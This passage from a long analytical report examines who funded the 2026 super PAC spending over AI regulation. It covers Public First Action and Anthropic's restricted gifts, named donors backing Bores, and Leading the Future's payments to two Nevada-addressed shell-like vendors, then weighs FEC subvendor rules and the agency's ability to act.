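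Carson gave the first figure to Brown and colleagues and said that the $30 million came from "nongovernmental organizations". The second comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, which adds that $20 million arrived in the last ten days of June, none of it from Anthropic. The third comes from Reuters' *The New Kingmakers* (2026). Other donors seem to have given little over the summer, since the increase roughly equals Anthropic's second gift.

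On these figures, Public First Action did not need Anthropic's money to fund its super PACs. The $24.3 million is less than the $30 million Carson says he had raised before Anthropic gave anything, and it would fit under the tax limit for a group spending $60 million. These figures are a better reply to the objection than Anthropic's own, which is that its gifts pay to educate the public, not to support or oppose candidates. Anthropic's reply answers the legal question, but not the question of what its gifts allowed the group to do with other donors' money.

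A spokesman told Reuters that about half of Public First Action's funds go toward elections. Half of $100 million is $50 million, and the group could hardly spend that much on elections unless Anthropic's $40 million covered its education work. Filings show only about half of that $50 million reaching the super PACs, so the spokesman may have been describing a plan.

The timing also suggests a link between Anthropic's gifts and the group's election spending. Public First Action had sent its super PACs just $50,000 by the end of 2025. Between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, it sent them $5.5 million, according to the dates in Citation Needed's *Public First*. But the network spent heavily in Texas, which held its primaries on 3 March, so it would have needed money in February anyway. Anthropic's gifts probably made it easier for the group to spend on elections,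 but nobody outside the group can say by how much, because that depends on what it would otherwise have spent on education.

Transformer expected the restriction to hurt Public First Action. In April it suggested that the group might prove "a paper tiger", since its super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. Jobs and Democracy then spent $13 million on Bores alone, so Public First Action evidently had other donors willing to fund election spending.

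Education is also hard to separate from campaigning. Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Gottheimer was up for election in 2026, like every member of the House. Because the ads did not tell anyone how to vote, they did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. Whether Anthropic's money paid for them is not public, but a restriction that follows the tax rules might well have allowed it.

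### Why the $24.3 million has no names attached

The super PACs' reports list Public First Action as the source of the $24.3 million. That satisfies the law, but public records don't show where Public First Action got the money.

The restriction on Anthropic's money makes it harder to identify who funds Public First Action's election spending. Until April, Anthropic appeared to be paying for it, but if the restriction holds, readers can rule out the only donor they know of. Transformer asked Public First Action how much of its money could go to elections, and the group's spokesperson did not answer. The spokesman who gave Reuters the $100 million figure declined to name the other donors.

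Carson told CNBC that, besides the nongovernmental organisations, employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had donated. But the organisations presumably have donors of their own, so even a list of Public First Action's direct donors might not show where all the money originally came from.

### The donors on the record

Much of the other money behind Bores has names attached, because it went straight to super PACs.

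| Super PAC | Main named donors | Public before the 23 June primary? |
|---|---|---|
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, $3.5 million | Yes |
| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler, $790,000; an OpenAI employee, $200,000; a Jane Street employee, $100,000 | At least in part |
| Public First | Dario Amodei, $1 million; five other Anthropic employees, $2.15 million; a DeepMind employee, $250,000 | No |

Larsen, the crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, gave You Can Push Back $3 million on 10 April and $500,000 on 21 April, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. You Can Push Back's report for May shows that he supplied all but $1,500 of its money. The committee filed the report on 10 June, so voters could have looked up its main donor almost two weeks before the primary.

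Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. Filings made the gift public on 15 July, three weeks after Bores lost, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported them the next day. Gifts from the five Anthropic employees arrived between 8 and 22 June and became public at the same time. Together, the six donors supplied over 90% of what Public First raised that quarter, and the committee passed nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy, which was then spending heavily on Bores. Public First followed the rules, as You Can Push Back did, but its report came too late for voters to use. Nothing on record suggests that Amodei or the committee chose the dates to avoid notice.

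Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave Dream NYC $290,000 of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026). He later gave another $500,000. Even a named donor's gifts can be easy to undercount. Transformer's *Anthropic* page copies names as committees file them, so it lists his gifts to Dream NYC on two lines, one with his surname first.

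The San Francisco news site Mission Local found that the most generous OpenAI employees also gave to the side opposing their company's president, Greg Brockman. Two of them gave a combined $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, and 16 gave a total of $86,000 to Bores's campaign.

### The "dark money" charge

Leading the Future complained to The New Republic about $21 million in spending for Bores, saying the money came from Anthropic and its allies through "5 dark-money super PACs". Super PACs must name their donors, so the term "dark money" fits only those funded by a nonprofit that does not disclose its own donors.

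Jobs and Democracy fits that description. It received $15.4 million from Public First Action and $4 million from the Public First super PAC, so about four fifths of its money has no traceable source. If the $13 million it spent for Bores came from the same mix, about $10.5 million of that was dark money, a little over half of the $19 million that AI safety groups spent on his behalf. The description does not fit You Can Push Back or Dream NYC.

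Leading the Future also blamed the wrong donor for the undisclosed money. The money most clearly linked to Anthropic came from its chief executive, its employees and one of its investors, all of whom are named in public records. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the nonprofit, but both parties say that money could not pay for ads supporting Bores.

Carson objected to the idea that his group was simply Anthropic's tool. He called the contest "two philosophical movements fighting it out", with wealthy supporters on every side. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy said that candidates who champion safeguards should not have to stand alone against Big Tech. Carson's reply fairly answers the claim that one company was buying a seat. Neither reply addresses the complaint about secrecy, which Carson could have answered by naming the donors. But Leading the Future was in a weak position to press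 that complaint, because its own nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors either.

### Should donors have to give their names?

The main argument for disclosure is that voters judge a message partly by who is paying for it. That argument is especially strong here because the networks' ads often didn't mention AI, so the donors' names were the best available clue to what the sponsors wanted.

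Disclosing donors' names helps voters only if it happens before the vote. HuffPost describes "pop-up" super PACs that the pro-Israel group AIPAC funded in the Illinois Democratic primaries. They formed only weeks before the election, and campaign finance records confirmed who was behind them only after the voting. Representative Jason Crow has introduced a bill against the practice. The delay in Amodei's case came from ordinary quarterly reporting, but it left voters in Manhattan just as uninformed.

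Public First Action's first policy aim is to make AI companies more transparent, and Anthropic's July announcement says that governments should be able to "verify companies’ safety claims". Critics can also reasonably ask, then, why the public should take the group's word about its donors and the restriction on Anthropic's gifts. A company that builds a dangerous product owes the public information about the danger, and a donor to a nonprofit poses no comparable risk. But the reason for wanting outside checks is much the same in both cases, namely that people with a stake in the answer should not be the only ones who can see the evidence.

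In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center calls for stronger transparency rules for everyone and draws little distinction between the camps. It groups OpenAI, Anthropic and their leading investors and executives as "Big AI", which it says has given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. It also doubts that disclosure is enough, because voters who know who paid for an ad still cannot match the spending. That is a good argument for spending limits, but it does not weaken the case for disclosure while there are no such limits.

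Defenders of anonymity have a serious precedent in a 1958 US Supreme Court ruling that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. Members whose names had been revealed had lost their jobs and faced physical danger. An engineer at OpenAI who gives to a group fighting the company president's super PAC might also worry about work. OpenAI says its employees are free to take part in politics, and several have given large sums under their own names. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have talent that is hard to replace and presumably have job security. But people who give openly are probably those who feel safest, so their example is weak evidence about those who stayed anonymous.

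Fear of retaliation is a much stronger reason to protect small donors than large ones. A foundation or billionaire who puts millions into elections is trying to exercise power over other people and can usually bear some criticism for it. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. A rule that covered only large gifts used for elections would protect an engineer who makes a small donation and fears retaliation, while still identifying the source of most of the money. It could also exempt gifts that a nonprofit keeps in a separate account and never spends on elections, which would let outsiders check whether a restriction like Anthropic's was followed.

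Public First Action might also object that naming its donors when its rivals don't would put it at a disadvantage, because rivals could attack those donors and some might stop giving. But Leading the Future's super PACs have named the sources of about $76 million. If Public First Action named the donors behind its $24.3 million, it would only be matching what its rival already does for most of its election money. The objection is stronger for money that never reaches a super PAC, because Build American AI could keep its donors secret while Public First Action named its own. A law that binds both sides would remove that problem. Until there is one, Public First Action could still name the large donors whose money it sends to its super PACs.

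## What do Leading the Future's filings leave out?

Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but their reports reveal very little about who ends up with the money. By the end of April 2026, the two affiliates that buy its ads had paid almost everything they spent to two new companies, neither of which had a website or any known customers outside the network. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors or its payments.

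### The payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide which consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay.

| | Think Big | American Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Company it paid | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
| Committee's total spending | $6,715,802 | $4,366,188 |
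| Amount paid to the company | $6,499,447 | $4,152,882 |
| Share of spending | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Company's address | Mailbox rental shop in Sparks, Nevada | Mail centre in Reno, Nevada |

The complaint puts American Mission's share at 94.4%, which counts only the payments for election ads. Including about $30,000 in overhead raises it to 95.1%. The complaint also repeats the double-counted total of $125 million for the network's donors. Neither slip affects its argument about the two companies.

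Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, 15 days after Think Big registered with the FEC and ten weeks after American Mission did. Campaign Legal Center found no other federal committee that had paid either company. Summit Ridge's only other known customer was American Mission Florida, the state committee that Leading the Future funds.

According to the filings, the two companies supplied nearly everything a campaign needs. Think Big paid Lantern for research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. It also paid Lantern about $600,000 for polling, without naming a pollster. One payment of $13,500 has no stated purpose.

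Many of the payments are $25 more than a round number, such as $20,025 for strategy consulting and $266,025 for polling, and one entry is a "payment processing fee" of exactly $25. It looks as if the companies were passing on bills for round amounts from other firms and adding a bank charge. The amounts only hint at this, because a company billing for its own work could add the same charge, and the complaint does not make this argument.

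By late October the total had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. The summary attributes $17.4 million to Summit Ridge and $21.3 million to Lantern, which adds up to $38.7 million. But the two rival networks also spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, so the Lantern figure may be a copying error, and "more than $30 million" is the safer figure for the total.

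Vendors may have their own reasons to stay out of the reports. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that some may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation. Others may worry about working for a network that supports both parties, since politicians press consultants to serve only one.

Vendors' names also help to enforce the rules against coordination between super PACs and candidates. A super PAC can coordinate illegally with a candidate through a consultant who works for both, and without the names, outsiders can't check for such an overlap. They also can't tell whether the affiliates hire firms connected to the network's own leaders. One of those leaders, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's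 AI fight*. If Think Big or American Mission hired the firm through Lantern or Summit Ridge, its name would not appear in their reports.

### When a committee must name its subvendors

Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. But a media firm usually spends part of its fee on subvendors, such as printers and film crews, which work for the committee and are paid through the media firm.

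In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list its media firm's subvendors. The FEC relied on the facts that the firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, that the two had negotiated their contract as independent parties, each looking after its own interests, and that the firm expected to have other clients.

Later FEC decisions narrowed this exemption. According to Campaign Legal Center, they require a committee to name the subvendor if the vendor is not independent of the committee, if the payment is unrelated to the vendor's contract, or if the vendor only passes the money along.

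One of those decisions concerned Woody Jenkins, who ran for the Senate in 1996. He paid a phone bank company through his media firm to keep the company's name out of his reports, because it had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. In another case, Steve Stockman's campaign paid vendors through a firm that a campaign official had started and that worked out of the campaign's headquarters. The FEC settled both cases.

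Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail the tests in the Mondale opinion. Each seems to work only for Leading the Future's network, and a company with one customer can hardly bargain with that customer as an equal. Campaign Legal Center also considers it implausible that companies only weeks old could provide so many specialist services themselves.

The argument is strongest on the lack of other clients. It is weaker on shared staff because the complaint does not identify who owns or runs either company. In the Stockman case, the FEC could point to a person who worked for both the campaign and the firm. The evidence here is circumstantial, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that two companies formed on the same day, with the same kind of address, each serve an affiliate of the same super PAC.

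The FEC can open an investigation if it finds "reason to believe" that a violation occurred, so the complaint doesn't have to prove one at this stage. Investigators could then ask for the companies' ownership records, contracts and bills. The public evidence seems good enough to justify an investigation.

### The defence

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, according to Bot Mutiny, and did not respond to The Intercept. Three Republican members of the FEC, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, defended such arrangements more fully in 2022, when they voted against pursuing a complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. In *Statement of Reasons*, they called the legal support for that case "remarkably thin" and noted that many campaigns had used similar arrangements and that the FEC had declined to act against them. In their view, a committee must name a subvendor only if the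 firm it pays merely passes the money on.

Leading the Future could describe Lantern and Summit Ridge as general contractors, which send the client one bill and choose and supervise the subcontractors themselves. If the two companies manage their subvendors' work, they do more than pass money along. A contractor with one large customer also has little need for a website. The super PACs report the date and amount of each payment and, with rare exceptions, its purpose.

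This is a serious defence, but it depends on facts that only the network and the two companies know. It also fits the Mondale opinion poorly, because the firm in that opinion expected to have other clients. Leading the Future could make the defence much more convincing by saying who runs the companies and what they do.

Campaign Legal Center has filed similar complaints against Lead Left, a super PAC active in Democratic primaries, and Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. It says Herrera's campaign paid over 99% of its 2026 spending to a company that doesn't appear in any state's corporate records. The practice evidently extends beyond AI money, which makes it more important for the FEC to say whether it is legal.

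### What happened to the Trump complaint

Campaign Legal Center's July 2020 complaint against the Trump campaign involved far more money. It alleged that two committees had hidden about $782 million in payments to subvendors and staff by sending the money through two firms. Campaign officials had apparently created one, American Made Media Consultants, and Trump's former campaign manager owned the other, Parscale Strategy. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* noted that American Made Media Consultants shared an address with the firm that handled the campaign's compliance work.

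In May 2022 the FEC's six members split 3–3 on whether there was reason to believe the committees had broken the law, then voted 4–2 to close the case. The three who voted against an investigation said it would be "enforcement-by-rumor", because the complaint relied on news reports with anonymous sources, and could consume too much of the agency's resources. They described their decision as prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to choose which cases to pursue.

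Colleagues on the other side objected in a statement published by the FEC. They pointed out that a motion to dismiss the case on that same ground had failed a few minutes before the vote to close it.

Campaign Legal Center sued and lost, first in the district court and then on appeal. In *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that courts may not review an FEC dismissal that rests on prosecutorial discretion as well as legal analysis, so it did not decide whether the payments were legal. Under that rule, three commissioners can block a case and keep it out of court by including limited resources among their reasons.

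The rule may not last. In October 2024 the full appeals court threw out its earlier judgment in a similar case, *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*, and agreed to rehear it, according to the FEC (2024). In its May 2026 complaint, Campaign Legal Center still described its own suit as ongoing.

Two of the objections to the Trump complaint would carry less weight against the new one. Campaign Legal Center now relies mostly on the super PACs' own reports and on corporate records, so nobody can fairly call its evidence rumour. The payments in the new complaint total about $10.7 million, so the investigation should also be much smaller. But the Trump complaint failed despite having better evidence that insiders controlled the firms.

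### Can the FEC act?

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a penalty. The agency lost its quorum in spring 2025 and later fell to two members, so it couldn't vote on the complaint before the November elections. It could still publish campaign finance reports and flag missing data.

The FEC may soon regain its quorum. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 7 December 2026, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought their confirmation likely. They would join two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. All four members would have to agree to open an investigation, which would be difficult for an agency known for splitting along party lines.

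The FEC's backlog has grown to more than 300 cases, and it will presumably start with the roughly one-third that are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge began in December 2025, so the agency would have until about the end of 2030 to seek penalties over them. It would also have fewer experienced staff, since it estimates that it lost 229 years of institutional knowledge through departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

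Campaign Legal Center can also sue if the FEC fails to act on a complaint within 120 days. That period ended in early September. A lawsuit would have achieved little while the FEC could not vote, but it could help once the agency has four members. In the Trump case, the group waited more than 600 days before suing over the delay, according to its *CLC v. FEC* page.

### Build American AI

The disclosure gaps are larger at Build American AI, a 501(c)(4). Axios reported when the group launched in October 2025 that it would spend "millions" promoting the industry's position on regulation. Leading the Future has reported giving it only $500,000, so the nonprofit either has other donors or expected to find some.

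The nonprofit is legally separate from the super PACs, but its leaders come from the same circle. Nathan Leamer, who runs it, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, and its legal president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there, according to Transformer. The nonprofit has also written a questionnaire asking candidates their views on AI policy. Crypto's political groups scored candidates in a similar way in 2024, so the nonprofit may be more involved in elections than its tax status suggests.

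In May 2026 Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. According to the passage Campaign Legal Center quotes, the nonprofit was funding "a coordinated influence campaign" that began with lifestyle influencers and promoted the American AI industry. Wired's headline said the campaign paid them to present Chinese AI as a threat. In January Leamer had told Politico that he expected a message about AI reviving manufacturing and helping consumers to work better.

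A video warning about Chinese AI does not ask anyone to vote for a candidate, so the nonprofit Build American AI has no reason to report it to the FEC. Even if the influencer names the sponsor, viewers can trace the video only as far as Build American AI.

FEC reports also do little to settle other claims about covert campaigning online. They would not necessarily show who paid for the fake-critic accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has reported. They cannot confirm or rule out an alleged link between the network and The Wire by Acutus, an automated news site, because they would not list a payment from the nonprofit to such a site.

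### Is this OpenAI's money?

The super PACs' filings show that the Brockmans' gifts were personal, and OpenAI would appear as a donor if it had given directly. It is therefore accurate to describe the network as "backed by OpenAI's president", but the evidence does not show that it is "funded by OpenAI".

A company can help a political group without giving it money, though. The best evidence that OpenAI did so is the reported involvement of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, in starting the super PAC. Lehane's job is to look after the company's political interests, so his involvement would be harder to dismiss as personal than Brockman's gifts. But campaign finance reports list gifts and payments, so they would not show whether he helped plan the group or only talked to its founders.

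OpenAI says that no outside group speaks for it. AI companies have stressed their independence from these groups, according to a syndicated story carried by ArcaMax. OpenAI's statement may well be true, but it leaves open whether its staff helped set up Leading the Future. Public filings can't show whether OpenAI has ever given money to Build American AI.

Brockman has since moved away from the group's message. A Reuters story from 21 October 2026, which Koltai links to, reported that he was urging AI safeguards while the group he had funded opposed regulation. He had already backed out of giving his second $25 million. He may have changed his mind, or he may always have wanted safeguards as long as Congress wrote them instead of the states.

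His statement is some evidence that Leading the Future does not speak for OpenAI's leaders on every point, but it can't show what the company wanted when the group began in August 2025. To find that out, an investigator would need the founders' messages or testimony and a list of Build American AI's donors.
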